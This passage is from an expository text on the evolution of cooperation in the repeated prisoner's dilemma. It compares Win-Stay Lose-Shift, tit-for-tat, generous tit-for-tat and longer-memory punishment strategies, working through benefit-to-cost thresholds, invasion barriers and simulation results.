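At δ = 0.9, the bound is 2.11 for k = 1, 1.58 for k = 2 and 1.27 for k = 5. As k grows, it approaches 1/δ, or 1.11, which is the bound for TFT against ALLD. A longer memory therefore helps less in short games, but it can still allow cooperation in games that are too short for WSLS. At b/c = 2, WSLS needs a game that never ends, while the strategy with k = 2 needs a δ of only about 0.62. *Memory-two strategies forming symmetric mutual reinforcement learning equilibrium in repeated prisoners' dilemma* (2021), which analysed players who learn from experience which moves give the highest payoff against each other, also found that the strategy with k = 2 is an equilibrium if b/c is above 1.5 and future rounds matter enough.

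A fixed punishment of k rounds and a random one that lasts k rounds on average (x = 1/k) reduce ALLD's payoff equally, but they differ greatly in how much they reduce the payoffs of the players who use them. The table compares them at the ratio where ALLD breaks even in a game without errors. The cooperation rates are for two players with the same strategy and an error rate of 1%.

| b/c | x in (1, 0, 0, x) | Average rounds to recover | Cooperation rate | k in all-or-none | Rounds to recover | Cooperation rate |
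|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 97% | 1 | 1 | 97% |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 6 | 90% | 2 | 2 | 95% |
| 1.33 | 0.33 | 13 | 82% | 3 | 3 | 93% |
| 1.2 | 0.2 | 33 | 66% | 5 | 5 | 90% |
| 1.1 | 0.1 | 118 | 39% | 10 | 10 | 81% |

All-or-none players recover faster because they count the same rounds and so return to cooperation together. Players who return at random often do so alone, and each failed attempt triggers more punishment. The random strategy needs k² + 2k − 2 rounds on average to recover, compared with k for the all-or-none strategy.

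Even so, all-or-none players cooperate less as k rises, because a slip leads to 2k + 1 defections and further slips during the punishment restart the count. Zhang, Wu and Wang derived the players' cooperation rate, which for two players is ε + (1 − 2ε)((1 − ε)² + ε²)ᵏ. Errors also raise the bounds slightly, as they do for WSLS. Hilbe and colleagues calculated a minimum ratio of 1.53 for k = 2 at ε = 0.01.

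Other ways of using two rounds of memory do not seem to help. Hilbe and colleagues checked all 65,536 deterministic memory-two strategies at this error rate, for ratios between 1 and 10. They found 11 that cooperate with themselves and earn strictly more against themselves than any other strategy in the set earns against them. Four are equivalent to all-or-none with k = 2, and only these are stable at ratios below two. Another four are equivalent to WSLS. The remaining three are versions of WSLS that punish one round late, and their minimum ratios are between 2.02 and 2.08.

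The same paper also explains why the all-or-none form keeps appearing. Suppose a strategy continues mutual cooperation, restores it within k rounds of an error, and punishes exploitation immediately and for at least k rounds. The paper proves that any strategy with these three properties must behave like all-or-none when errors are rare. A player who must punish for at least k rounds and recover within k rounds has no choice about how long to punish.

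A player can resist ALLD without a long memory. Hilbe and colleagues note that a player who always returns cooperation and forgives a defection with probability 1/(k + 1) has the same bound of (k + 1)/k. But ALLC can spread among these players, whereas all-or-none players keep it out the same way WSLS players do.

### Whether evolution finds longer punishments

For two rounds of memory, the simulations match the equilibrium analysis well. Hilbe and colleagues started with 100 defectors and introduced ten million random mutants. Cooperation rose sharply with memory-two strategies once b/c passed 1.5, but with memory-one strategies it rose more gradually and became substantial only above two. Even at a ratio of 3, where WSLS would have been stable, the most abundant memory-two strategies were closer to all-or-none with k = 2 than to WSLS.

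Longer memory raised cooperation substantially only when the players remembered when each move took place. In further simulations, they knew only how often each of them had cooperated in the last two or three rounds, and remembering more rounds had little effect. Glynatsi, Nowak and Hilbe (2024), in *Conditional cooperation with longer memory*, found the same difference among players who respond only to the other player's past moves.

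There is much less evidence for the five rounds of memory that a ratio of 1.2 requires. A full memory-five strategy has 1,024 entries, so random mutation is very unlikely to produce the right strategy. Researchers have instead added suitable strategies by hand and observed whether they spread. Zhang, Wu and Wang let all-or-none strategies with k from 1 to 50 compete, and k = 16 was the most abundant. Players with a small k lost to those with a larger k, while players with a very large k cooperated too little among themselves.

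The player with the longer memory wins these encounters because all-or-none players with different values of k cannot coordinate. Suppose a WSLS player and a player with k = 2 have just made different moves. Both defect in the next round. The WSLS player then cooperates, but the other player is still punishing, so their moves differ again and the cycle repeats. The player with the longer memory does not cooperate until another error occurs, and the WSLS player is no better off than against ALLD. An all-or-none strategy therefore does well only if enough players have the same k.

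Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Evolutionary dynamics under coordinated reciprocity*, designed a strategy that avoids this problem. Each player keeps a tally that rises by one when the two moves match and usually falls by one when they differ. The player cooperates only when the tally is at a set maximum, and a mismatch at that point resets it to zero. Like k in the all-or-none strategies, the maximum must be at least c/(b − c), which is 5 when b/c is 1.2. But players with different maximums can still cooperate with each other, and a mismatch during recovery does not erase all their progress.

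In these simulations, populations that could use any deterministic memory-one or memory-two strategy sustained little cooperation at b/c = 1.2. Adding the tally strategy with a maximum of 8 or more raised cooperation considerably, although it was only one strategy among more than 65,000. Selection can therefore favour a long, well-coordinated punishment at a low b/c once someone has introduced it. The simulations do not show how a population would arrive at such a strategy by itself.

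Memory length can also evolve, but long memories seem less likely to evolve when the benefit-to-cost ratio is low, which is when they are more useful for sustaining cooperation. Longer memories did evolve in the simulations of *Small groups and long memories promote cooperation*, which attributes their value to more effective punishment. However, *Grouping promotes both partnership and rivalry with long memory in direct reciprocity* reports that in well-mixed populations, memories became longer than expected by chance only when both the benefit and the population were large. When either was small, memories became shorter, and most players used simple strategies that protected them from exploitation but did not establish cooperation.

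## When does Win-Stay Lose-Shift replace defectors?

A population of WSLS players can keep defectors out once b/c exceeds two, but a few WSLS players cannot invade a population of defectors at any ratio, because each cooperates with defectors in every other round and gets nothing in return. WSLS players do better than defectors only when they are common enough to meet one another often, and how common they must be depends on b/c.

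### Bounds of two, three and four

In a long game with few errors, the two strategies earn the following average payoffs per round.

| | Against WSLS | Against ALLD |
|---|---|---|
| **WSLS earns** | b − c | −c/2 |
| **ALLD earns** | b/2 | 0 |

Suppose a share x of a large population plays WSLS and the rest play ALLD. A WSLS player then earns x(b − c) − (1 − x)c/2 on average and an ALLD player earns xb/2. WSLS does better if

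x > c/(b − c).

Selection removes WSLS below this share and ALLD above it. Nowak, Sasaki and colleagues, in *Emergence of cooperation and evolutionary stability in finite populations*, call such a share an invasion barrier. For WSLS, the barrier falls from 67% of the population when b/c is 2.5 to 50% at 3, 33% at 4 and 10% at 11, but it never reaches zero.

Three bounds follow from this one formula.

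- WSLS resists a rare defector if the barrier is below 100%, which requires b/c > 2.
- WSLS earns more than ALLD in a half-and-half population if the barrier is below 50%, which requires b/c > 3. Game theorists then call WSLS risk-dominant, because it is the better choice for someone who thinks the other player equally likely to use either strategy.
- Weak selection favours a single WSLS mutant among defectors if the barrier is below one third, which requires b/c > 4.

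The bound of four comes from the one-third law, which Nowak and colleagues proved for large populations under weak selection. A mutant counts as favoured if its chance of taking over a population of size N is higher than 1/N. The law is puzzling at first because a single mutant starts far below a share of one third, where selection works against it.

Ohtsuki, Bordalo and Nowak (2007), in *The one-third law of evolutionary dynamics*, explained where the number comes from. Under weak selection, the number of mutants goes up and down almost at random. Most attempts at invasion fail while the mutants are few, and only the rare successful one passes through every number up to N. Ohtsuki and colleagues counted the steps in which the number of mutants changes, since only these affect the outcome. An attempt that starts with one mutant takes an average of 2(N − j)/N such steps while there are j mutants.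 In a population of 100, that is 1.98 steps with one mutant present, one step with 50 and 0.02 steps with 99. Averaged over all these steps, mutants make up a third of the population, so each player meets two residents for every mutant. A WSLS mutant is therefore favoured if

(b − c) + 2(−c/2) > b/2 + 2(0),

which simplifies to b > 4c.

Being favoured in this sense is only a small advantage. With b = 5, c = 1, a population of 100 and a game that contributes a thousandth of each player's fitness, Nowak and colleagues' approximation gives a WSLS mutant a 1.007% probability of taking over, compared with 1% for a neutral mutant.

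Smaller populations need a higher benefit-to-cost ratio. The exact condition for N players is b/c > (4N − 5)/(N − 5), which is 4.16 for a population of 100 and 5 for a population of 20. With five players or fewer, no ratio is high enough, because helping one of so few competitors puts a player behind the rest. Stronger selection also raises the required ratio, since it acts more strongly against the mutants while they are few. Ohtsuki and colleagues note that as selection becomes very strong, a population at one equilibrium never reaches the other. The required ratio for a single mutant is therefore at least four, and usually higher.

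The bound of three also matters in finite populations, because under weak selection a risk-dominant strategy replaces its rival more often than the reverse. When b/c is between three and four, selection opposes both WSLS replacing ALLD and ALLD replacing WSLS, but it opposes the second more strongly, so the population spends most of its time playing WSLS.

The one-third law also applies to a defector in a WSLS population. ALLD earns more than WSLS only when its share of the population exceeds (b − 2c)/(b − c), which is below one third when b/c is less than 2.5. At ratios between 2 and 2.5, the first few defectors earn less than the WSLS players around them, but a defector is still more likely to take over than a neutral mutant. Nowak and colleagues call a strategy evolutionarily stable in a finite population only if selection opposes both the start of an invasion and complete replacement.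 By this standard, WSLS is stable against ALLD in a large population under weak selection only if b/c is above 2.5.

All three bounds rise when games are shorter. If another round follows each one with probability δ, the barrier becomes c/(δ(b − c)), and the bounds become 1 + 1/δ, 1 + 2/δ and 1 + 3/δ. At δ = 0.9, they are 2.11, 3.22 and 4.33.

### The simulations of 1993

WSLS nevertheless became common in the simulations that made it famous, Nowak and Sigmund's 1993 study of mixed populations of stochastic memory-one strategies. Brembs (1996) describes the design in *Chaos, cheating and cooperation*. Each of 40 runs began with a population that cooperated half the time regardless of earlier moves. Every 100 generations on average, a small amount of a randomly drawn mutant strategy entered the population. Strategies grew or shrank according to their payoffs, and those that fell below a share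 of 0.1% dropped out. The payoffs were apparently Axelrod's 5, 3, 1 and 0, which Brembs gives for the game.

In one typical run, a strategy close to ALLD took over after some abrupt early shifts. A strategy close to TFT invaded after about 92,000 generations and soon gave way to a more generous one. Still more forgiving strategies drifted in, and defectors exploited them until a strategy close to Grim dominated. TFT returned, and this time (0.999, 0.001, 0.007, 0.946), a strategy close to WSLS, replaced it and was still in place after ten million generations. More than 80% of the runs ended with a strategy of this kind.

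That is surprising with these payoffs, because 2R equals T + P and exact WSLS does slightly worse against itself than ALLD does against it. But the winning strategy returns to cooperation after mutual defection only 94.6% of the time, so a defector exploits it a little less often than it exploits WSLS. ALLD earns about 2.95 per round against this strategy, while two players using the strategy earn about 2.99 each. Brembs mentions that even (0.999, 0.001, 0.001, 0.995) is stable against ALLD. The runs are therefore evidence for a strategy close to WSLS, in a game where WSLS itself is borderline.

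Axelrod's payoffs do not yield a benefit-to-cost ratio. In the donation game, a player gains the cost c by defecting, whatever the other player does. In Axelrod's game, a player gains 2 by defecting against a cooperator but only 1 by defecting against a defector, so no benefit b and cost c can reproduce his payoffs.

Sigmund's *Complex Adaptive Systems and the Evolution of Reciprocation* reports that long simulations usually reach "meta-stable" cooperation based on WSLS when T + P is less than 2R. Cooperation emerged only after a stern retaliator such as TFT had invaded the defectors. WSLS then replaced the retaliator.

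### How tit-for-tat lowers the bound

Imhof and colleagues calculated how much difference TFT makes. They modelled a population of N players in an endlessly repeated game with rare errors. Strategies spread by a Moran process, in which fitness is a fixed baseline plus the player's average payoff, and offspring occasionally adopt a different strategy at random. A higher baseline weakens selection because payoffs then make up less of a player's fitness. They took mutation to be very rare and then let the population grow. They call a strategy selected if the share of time the population spends with it approaches 100%.

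Their results depend heavily on which strategies are available.

| Available strategies | Selected strategy |
|---|---|
| ALLD, TFT | TFT at every ratio above 1 |
| ALLD, TFT, ALLC | ALLD at every ratio |
| ALLD, WSLS | WSLS above 3 if selection is weak, and above about 3.6 if it is strong; otherwise ALLD |
| ALLD, WSLS, ALLC | WSLS above 3 if selection is weak; ALLD below 3 |
| ALLD, WSLS, ALLC, TFT | WSLS above 2 at any selection strength; ALLD below 2 |

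TFT is never selected once ALLC is available, but its presence lowers the critical ratio for WSLS from three or more to two. The 3.6 figure applies when baseline fitness is no higher than the cost of cooperation. The authors' formula gives a critical ratio of about 3.07 when the baseline is ten times the cost.

To see why TFT matters so much, suppose b/c is 2.5 and errors occur 1% of the time. If only WSLS and ALLD are available, selection favours WSLS only once it exceeds 67% of the population, while ALLD needs only 33%. Below its threshold, each strategy can spread only by chance, against selection. In a large population, WSLS is far less likely than ALLD to reach its threshold, so ALLD prevails.

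TFT faces a much lower barrier. A TFT player rarely cooperates with a defector, so it loses only about εc per round relative to ALLD. Errors make two TFT players cooperate only half the time, but each still earns (b − c)/2 per round. TFT therefore outperforms ALLD once it makes up about 1.4% of the population, or even less if errors are rarer.

Once TFT has taken over, there are two ways forward.

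- A WSLS mutant earns (b − c)/2 per round against TFT, exactly what TFT players earn from one another. Two WSLS players earn nearly b − c together, so WSLS gains an advantage as soon as there are a few of them.
- An ALLC mutant earns nearly b − c against TFT from the start, so it spreads even more easily. Both WSLS and ALLD can then invade, because both earn more than ALLC does in an ALLC population.

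If ALLD takes over from ALLC, the population has to wait for TFT again, but if WSLS takes over, the cycle stops. As long as b is more than 2c, none of the other three strategies earns as much against WSLS as WSLS players earn from each other. To replace WSLS, ALLD would have to reach a third of the population by chance, with no intermediate strategy to help it. Because the population moves into WSLS much more easily than it moves out, the outcome depends only on whether WSLS resists ALLD, and the critical ratio b/c falls to two.

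Nowak and colleagues found that TFT gets started most quickly in populations of intermediate size. In very small populations, helping a competitor is too great a disadvantage, and in very large ones, selection is too effective at eliminating the first TFT players. Baek and colleagues calculated that in a population of 100, a single TFT mutant takes over from ALLD with a probability of 1.3%, compared with 1% for a neutral mutant. Similarly, for games without errors that last n rounds on average, the one-third law implies that weak selection in a large population favours a TFT mutant among defectors when b/c exceeds 1 + 3/(n − 1). For ten rounds, b/c must exceed 1.33 for a TFT mutant and 4.33 for a WSLS mutant.

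Imhof and colleagues also calculated how much time a population of 10,000 spends playing each strategy, with c = 1 and a baseline fitness of 10. TFT and ALLC account for the small amounts of time left over.

| b/c | ALLD | WSLS |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 97.4% | 0.8% |
| 2.0 | 92.0% | 6.1% |
| 2.5 | 3.4% | 96.5% |
| 3.0 | 0.0% | 100.0% |

The change is steep, but ALLD still dominates at a ratio of exactly two. Even in a population this large, WSLS needs a somewhat higher ratio to dominate.

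These figures depend on a hand-picked set of four strategies, three of them reactive. *Picking strategies in games of cooperation* proposes principles for choosing such sets, starting with the principle that the strategies should be unbiased and computationally equivalent. Imhof and colleagues showed how much adding one strategy can change the results. When they added a GTFT strategy that forgives one defection in ten, the population spent 63% of its time with GTFT at b/c = 1.5 and 67% at b/c = 2. A version that forgives one in three did well only at b/c = 2, where the population spent 49% of its time with it, and one that forgives half of all defections did badly at both ratios. At b/c = 2.5, WSLS prevailed more than 92% of the time whichever version was present. WSLS therefore prevails among these strategies when b/c is above 2, but cooperation can be common at lower ratios if a suitably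 strict form of GTFT is available.

In prisoner's dilemmas other than the donation game, TFT cannot always help WSLS replace ALLD. Two TFT players who make errors receive the average of the four payoffs, (T + R + P + S)/4. If mutual defection gives more than this, ALLD beats TFT whatever their shares of the population, and WSLS has to overcome ALLD with less help. This never happens in the donation game, where mutual defection gives 0 and the average is (b − c)/2.

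### How stable is a WSLS population?

Dal Bó and Pujals proved the strongest positive result on what WSLS can withstand once it is established. When 2R exceeds T + P, WSLS repels every mixture of invaders up to a certain size. They call this property a uniformly large basin of attraction, because that size does not shrink as players become more patient or errors become rarer.

Invaders can succeed together where each would fail alone, so the proof covers rivals in pairs, together with the resident. Dal Bó and Pujals also show that the conclusion holds under any rule for how strategies spread, as long as only those with above-average payoffs become more common.

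ALLD remains an equilibrium, but it fails this test for the same reason that it loses to TFT in the model of Imhof and colleagues. The share of TFT players that it can repel shrinks towards zero as errors become rarer. More generally, Dal Bó and Pujals proved that any strategy that never forgives must fail. They also proved that a symmetric strategy, meaning one that prescribes the same move to both players after any history, can pass only if it returns to nearly full cooperation after every history.

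*No strategy can win in the repeated prisoner's dilemma* (García and van Veelen, 2018) seems to reach the opposite conclusion. It considers indirect invasions, in which a mutant that does exactly as well as the residents spreads by chance and makes room for another mutant that could not have invaded alone. For example, ALLC can spread by chance in a population of TFT, which allows ALLD to invade. The paper reports García and van Veelen's earlier proof that every equilibrium of the repeated game can be invaded indirectly if the set of possible strategies is unrestricted. Even a more sophisticated strategy can be invaded this way, because a mutant can always differ from it in situations that never arise when the two play each other.

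WSLS is vulnerable in the same way in a long game without errors, because ALLC can spread among WSLS players by chance. ALLD can then invade once ALLC makes up more than (b − 2c)/b of the population, which is 20% when b/c is 2.5, 33% when it is 3 and 80% when it is 10. This indirect invasion takes longer when b/c is higher, but it remains possible at any ratio.

The two conclusions are compatible because Dal Bó and Pujals assume errors, while the argument about indirect invasion relies on exact ties in payoff. Errors eventually lead to every possible situation, so two strategies that differ in any situation will eventually act differently, and their payoffs will usually differ. Selection therefore removes ALLC players from a WSLS population when there are errors. How well this protects WSLS depends on how often errors happen in a typical game. If most games end before anyone makes an error,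 ALLC players earn almost as much as WSLS players, and in a small population chance can outweigh the difference.

Numerical calculations in *A simple learning strategy that realizes robust cooperation better than Pavlov* (Wakano and Yamamura, 2001) suggested that neither WSLS nor any other cooperative strategy is evolutionarily stable against all stochastic memory-one mutants. That cannot hold in the donation game when every player makes errors at the same rate and b/c is above the bound for WSLS, because any intentional departure from WSLS then lowers a player's payoff, even if the player departs only some of the time. The finding is easier to understand for payoffs like Axelrod's, where a WSLS variant that is slow to return to cooperation resists ALLD. Mutants that return sooner earn slightly more, so they push the population back towards exact WSLS, which does not resist ALLD.

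A WSLS population can therefore be stable in the sense that no rare mutant earns more, and even in the sense that it recovers from any sufficiently small invasion. But in a finite population that keeps producing mutants, enough defectors will eventually accumulate by chance to replace WSLS. The share of time that defectors prevail depends on how long this takes compared with the return to WSLS. In Imhof and colleagues' model with four strategies, a population of 10,000 still spends about 3% of its time with ALLD at b/c = 2.5. With an unlimited set of strategies, García and van Veelen expect populations to keep moving between equilibria with different levels of cooperation. They think the amount of cooperation over time depends more on which mutants appear than on how sophisticated the strategies are.

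All these results also hold b and c fixed. When Stewart and Plotkin let mutations change the payoffs as well as the strategies, cooperative strategies were robust and dominant at first, but strategies that defect against each other soon replaced them.

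## Which reactive strategies can hold cooperation in place?

Unlike WSLS players, reactive players can adjust their retaliation by choosing how often to forgive, and some of them can keep defectors out at any benefit-to-cost ratio above one. They only have to retaliate often enough that a defector loses as much as it saves by defecting. The lower the ratio, the less often they can forgive.

### The square of reactive strategies

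A reactive strategy has only two probabilities, so we can draw it as a point in a square, with p increasing from left to right and q from bottom to top. ALLD is in the bottom left corner, ALLC in the top right and TFT in the bottom right. The GTFT strategies lie along the right-hand edge between TFT and ALLC, with the more forgiving ones higher up. The strategy in the top left corner cooperates only after a defection, the reverse of TFT.

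Let r = p − q, which is how much more likely a player is to cooperate after the other player cooperates than after the other player defects. For TFT, r is 1, and for GTFT it is 1 − q. Along the diagonal from ALLD to ALLC, r is 0 because players ignore what the other player did.

If two players use the same strategy and each cooperates in a share s of rounds, then s = q + rs, so

s = q/(1 − r) = q/(1 − p + q).

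LaPorte and Nowak (2023) point out in *A geometric process of evolutionary game dynamics* that strategies with the same s lie on a straight line through the TFT corner. All these lines meet at TFT, so small changes there have large effects. Two players at (1, 0.01), who forgive one defection in a hundred, end up cooperating all the time, while two players at (0.99, 0), who fail to return cooperation one time in a hundred, end up defecting all the time. Two TFT players who make errors cooperate only half the time because their actual strategy, (1 − ε, ε), is equally far from the edges p = 1 and q = 0.

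Errors turn cooperation into defection at the same rate as they turn defection into cooperation, so two TFT players cooperate in only half of rounds in the long run. A little forgiveness makes cooperation more common, and two GTFT players who forgive one defection in ten cooperate in 92% of rounds when ε = 0.01.

*The Optimal Level of Generosity in a Selfish, Uncertain Environment* (Molander, 1985) showed that some unconditional generosity repairs the damage that errors do to tit-for-tat (TFT), without inviting exploitation. The safe amount of generosity depends on the benefit-to-cost ratio, b/c.

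### When does cooperating more pay?

Suppose a mutant plays an endless game against a resident who uses (p, q), and cooperates in a share x of rounds. The resident responds only to the mutant's last move, and so cooperates in a share px + q(1 − x) = q + rx of rounds. The mutant's average payoff per round is therefore

b(q + rx) − cx = bq + (br − c)x.

In *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games*, Wolfe and Plotkin (2026) explain the term in brackets. Each additional unit of cooperation lowers the mutant's payoff by c, but it also raises the resident's cooperation by r, which gives the mutant br in return. Cooperating more therefore increases the mutant's payoff exactly when r is greater than c/b.

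The formula holds however sophisticated the mutant is, because the mutant's payoff depends only on how much it cooperates in total. A mutant with a long memory earns no more than one that cooperates at random equally often. The best reply to the resident is ALLC if r is greater than c/b and ALLD if r is less than c/b. If r equals c/b, every mutant earns bq, and the resident's strategy is called an equalizer.

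LaPorte and Nowak call the set of strategies with r greater than c/b the cooperative region. It is a triangle in the TFT corner of the square. Two of its sides have length 1 − c/b, so its area is (1 − c/b)²/2.

| b/c | r must exceed | Share of the square in the cooperative region | Most forgiving stable GTFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0.91 | 0.4% | q = 0.09 |
| 1.5 | 0.67 | 5.6% | q = 0.33 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 12.5% | q = 0.50 |
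| 3 | 0.33 | 22.2% | q = 0.67 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 28.1% | q = 0.75 |

A randomly chosen strategy is thus four times as likely to reward cooperation enough at a ratio of 3 as at 1.5. The share of such strategies always stays below one half, because strategies on or above the diagonal don't reward cooperation at all.

### The two stable edges

A strategy in the cooperative region is not necessarily stable. If the residents sometimes defect against one another, a mutant who cooperates more will earn more than they do. For example, with b = 3 and c = 1, players who use (0.8, 0.2) cooperate with each other half the time and earn 1 per round. An ALLC mutant among them earns 1.4.

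The residents must therefore cooperate as much as possible, which requires p = 1. Since r is then 1 − q, the stable cooperative strategies are the GTFT strategies (1, q) with q below 1 − c/b. Outside the cooperative region, the residents must never cooperate with each other, which requires q = 0. The stable strategies there are the defectors (p, 0) with p below c/b. They include ALLD and players who often return cooperation, but not often enough to make cooperating with them worthwhile.

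Lesigang, Hilbe and Glynatsi (2026) proved in *Characterisation of reactive Nash equilibria in repeated additive games* that the strategies on these two edges and the equalizers are the only reactive strategies that are best replies to themselves. To test whether a reactive strategy is a best reply to itself, we need only compare its payoff against itself with what ALLD and ALLC would earn against it.

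The cooperative edge has length 1 − c/b and the defecting edge has length c/b, so they are equally long when b/c = 2. The defecting edge is twice as long as the cooperative one when b/c = 1.5, and half as long when b/c = 3. When Tkadlec and colleagues simulated evolution at b/c = 2, nearly all the commonly used strategies were close to these two edges, whatever the mutation rate.

The rest of the bottom edge, where p is above c/b, contains what *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games* (2012) calls extortion strategies. They reward cooperation just enough to make ALLC the best reply, but keep most of the gains. With b = 3 and c = 1, a player who uses (0.5, 0) earns 2.5 per round against an ALLC player, who earns 0.5. Two players who both use (0.5, 0) earn nothing from each other, so more cooperative mutants can invade.

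### How much can GTFT forgive?

GTFT players cooperate with an ALLD player in a fraction q of rounds, so the ALLD player earns bq, while GTFT players earn b − c from each other. The table compares these payoffs at two ratios, with c = 1.

| | b/c = 1.5 | b/c = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| ALLD against GTFT with q = 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| ALLD against GTFT with q = 0.4 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| ALLD against GTFT with q = 0.6 | 0.9 | 1.8 |
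| ALLD against GTFT with q = 0.8 | 1.2 | 2.4 |
| Two GTFT players | 0.5 | 2.0 |

When the benefit of cooperation is 1.5 times its cost, players using Generous Tit-for-Tat (GTFT) can forgive up to a third of defections before players who always defect (ALLD) earn more than they do. If the benefit is three times the cost, GTFT players can forgive up to two thirds.

A GTFT strategy that forgives a defection with probability q resists ALLD if b/c is above 1/(1 − q). This threshold approaches one as q approaches zero, so at any ratio above one, a strict enough GTFT strategy resists ALLD. A GTFT player who forgives half of all defections needs a ratio above two, the same as WSLS, because both cooperate with an ALLD player in half of all rounds.

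If another round follows with probability δ, cooperating still costs c now, but it raises the expected benefit in the next round by only δbr. GTFT players who open with cooperation therefore make defection unprofitable if

q ≤ 1 − c/(δb).

At δ = 0.9, reactive strategies can forgive up to 26% of defections and still sustain cooperation when b/c is 1.5, and up to 63% when b/c is 3. If b/c is below 1/δ, the bound for tit-for-tat (TFT), no forgiveness rate q can sustain cooperation.

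Errors also weaken the link between what a player does and how the other responds. A resident who intends to play (1, q) has an actual r of (1 − 2ε)(1 − q). At ε = 0.01, the strictest reactive strategy, TFT, resists ALLD if b/c is above 1.02, while WSLS resists it only if b/c is above 2.04.

However, errors keep GTFT players from cooperating with each other all the time. If r is still above c/b, an ALLC mutant cooperates slightly more than the residents and so earns slightly more. Only the GTFT strategy with r exactly equal to c/b remains an exact equilibrium, because every mutant earns the same against it. Glynatsi and colleagues proved that when errors are very rare, almost all the other stable GTFT strategies remain approximate equilibria, meaning that no mutant can gain more than a negligible amount. They still keep out ALLD, but selection does not stop them from drifting towards ALLC.

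The most forgiving stable GTFT recovers well from errors. Each defection provokes c/b further defections on average, and each of those provokes c/b more, so a single slip leads to an average of 1/(1 − c/b) defections, counting the slip itself. When b/c is 1.5, that is three defections, the same number as between two WSLS players. At a ratio of 1.2, it is six. The players then cooperate in 94% of rounds at ε = 0.01, compared with 90% for all-or-none players, who need five rounds of memory at that ratio. At low ratios, GTFT supports more cooperation than all-or-none strategies with less memory, but it lacks their protection against ALLC.

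### Other payoffs and other moves

In a general prisoner's dilemma, there are two separate limits on forgiveness. *Repeated PD game with stochastic reactive strategies*, a lecture on work that Nowak and Sigmund published in 1990 and 1992, gives the safe level of q as the smaller of

1 − (T − R)/(R − S) and (R − P)/(T − P).

The first limit makes a single defection unprofitable. A player who defects once and then cooperates again earns T in the first round and, on average, qR + (1 − q)S in the second, instead of 2R over both rounds. The second limit makes permanent defection unprofitable, because an ALLD player earns qT + (1 − q)P per round instead of R. In the donation game, both limits equal 1 − c/b.

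With Axelrod's payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the first limit is 1/3 and the second is 1/2. GTFT players who forgive half of all defections would deter permanent defection but invite occasional defection. If they forgive less than a third, they deter both.

Lesigang and colleagues extended the analysis to games with more than two moves. In one example, players can cooperate fully at a cost of 1, cooperate moderately at a cost of 0.5 and a benefit of 2, or defect. A population can sustain full cooperation if players respond to moderate cooperation by withdrawing at least 0.5 of expected benefit, and to defection by withdrawing at least 1. These amounts are what the other player saves by cooperating less.

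Simulations of evolution in a population of 100, with 100 million random mutants, varied the benefit of full cooperation from 2.2 to 4. Moderately cooperative equilibria were the most common when this benefit was low, and fully cooperative ones replaced them as it rose. At a benefit of 3, full cooperation would have earned everyone 2 instead of 1.5, yet mutants invaded the moderate equilibria least often. Equalizers were rare throughout, and mutants invaded them more often than any other class of equilibrium.

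### What happens when strategies change in small steps?

Nowak and Sigmund (1990) also studied where a population ends up if its strategy changes only gradually. They used adaptive dynamics. As LaPorte, Hilbe and Nowak (2023) describe this method in *Adaptive dynamics of memory-one strategies in the repeated donation game*, everyone uses nearly the same strategy, mutants differ from it only very slightly, and the population moves in the direction that raises a mutant's payoff fastest.

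For reactive strategies, the payoff formula gives the direction in which p and q evolve. A mutant with a slightly higher p or q cooperates slightly more, which raises its payoff inside the cooperative region and lowers it outside. Both probabilities therefore rise inside the region and fall outside it. On the line r = c/b, changing p or q does not affect the mutant's payoff, so the population cannot cross the line.

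The rate of change of p is proportional to q, and that of q is proportional to 1 − p. The population therefore moves along an arc of a circle centred on the TFT corner. If it starts at (0.7, 0.2), for example, it stays 0.36 from TFT.

- At b/c = 3, r = 0.5 is above c/b. The population moves up and to the right until it reaches (1, 0.36), a GTFT strategy well below the limit of 0.67.
- At b/c = 1.5, r = 0.5 is below c/b. The population moves down and to the left until it reaches (0.64, 0), where players still return cooperation 64% of the time but nobody offers any.

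If the players initially cooperate less than half the time, the population may instead settle on the line r = c/b, among the equalizers. Small steps alone never take a population from the defecting edge to the cooperative edge, at any benefit-to-cost ratio.

The outcome can be different when many strategies compete. In 1992, Nowak and Sigmund put 99 random reactive strategies into competition with one close to TFT, and let each grow in proportion to its payoff. According to the lecture notes, ALLD-like strategies spread first, until they had eliminated the cooperators they exploited. Strategies close to TFT then took over, and increasingly generous ones replaced them until q reached the safe limit. *Evolution of cooperation in a particular case of the infinitely repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2015) reduced this experiment to its three main strategies and set out to prove that GTFT eventually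 eliminates the other two from a range of starting mixtures, as long as it doesn't forgive too much.

Wolfe and Plotkin studied players who learn for themselves instead of copying others. At each step, all 2,500 players adjusted p and q slightly in the direction that most increased their own average payoff against the population. Their starting strategies were random, and b/c was 2. The average r in such a population is zero, so almost everyone gained by cooperating less, and forgiveness fell sharply. When all players learned at the same rate, the population ended at ALLD. When their learning rates varied enough, it reached GTFT with q close to the limit of 0.5.

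By the time the slow learners began to adjust much, the other players were mostly defecting, so how the slow learners responded to cooperation hardly affected their own payoffs. They lowered q but kept a high p. Once forgiveness had disappeared, enough of them still reliably returned cooperation to make cooperating worthwhile again.

GTFT at its limit also has a weakness among these learners. If the players become slightly too forgiving, r falls below c/b and everyone gains by cooperating less. Wolfe and Plotkin disturbed GTFT populations at random in 500 simulations for each kind of learning. Populations returned to full reciprocity in every simulation with varied learning rates and in none with a single rate.

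### Remembering several rounds

Reactive players who remember more than one round can treat an isolated defection differently from a run of defections. Glynatsi and colleagues worked out which reactive strategies can sustain full cooperation in equilibrium, and called these partner strategies. With one round of memory, the partner strategies are the stable GTFT strategies.

With two rounds, a reactive strategy has four probabilities, p_CC, p_CD, p_DC and p_DD, where the second letter is the other player's most recent move. It is a partner if and only if

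p_CC = 1, (p_CD + p_DC)/2 ≤ 1 − c/(2b) and p_DD ≤ 1 − c/b.

The last condition keeps out ALLD. The middle one keeps out a player who alternates between cooperation and defection, earning b(p_CD + p_DC) − c every two rounds instead of the 2(b − c) from mutual cooperation. At b/c = 1.5, a partner can cooperate with probability at most 0.67 on average if its co-player defected once in the last two rounds, and at most 0.33 if its co-player defected twice. At b/c = 3, these limits rise to 0.83 and 0.67.

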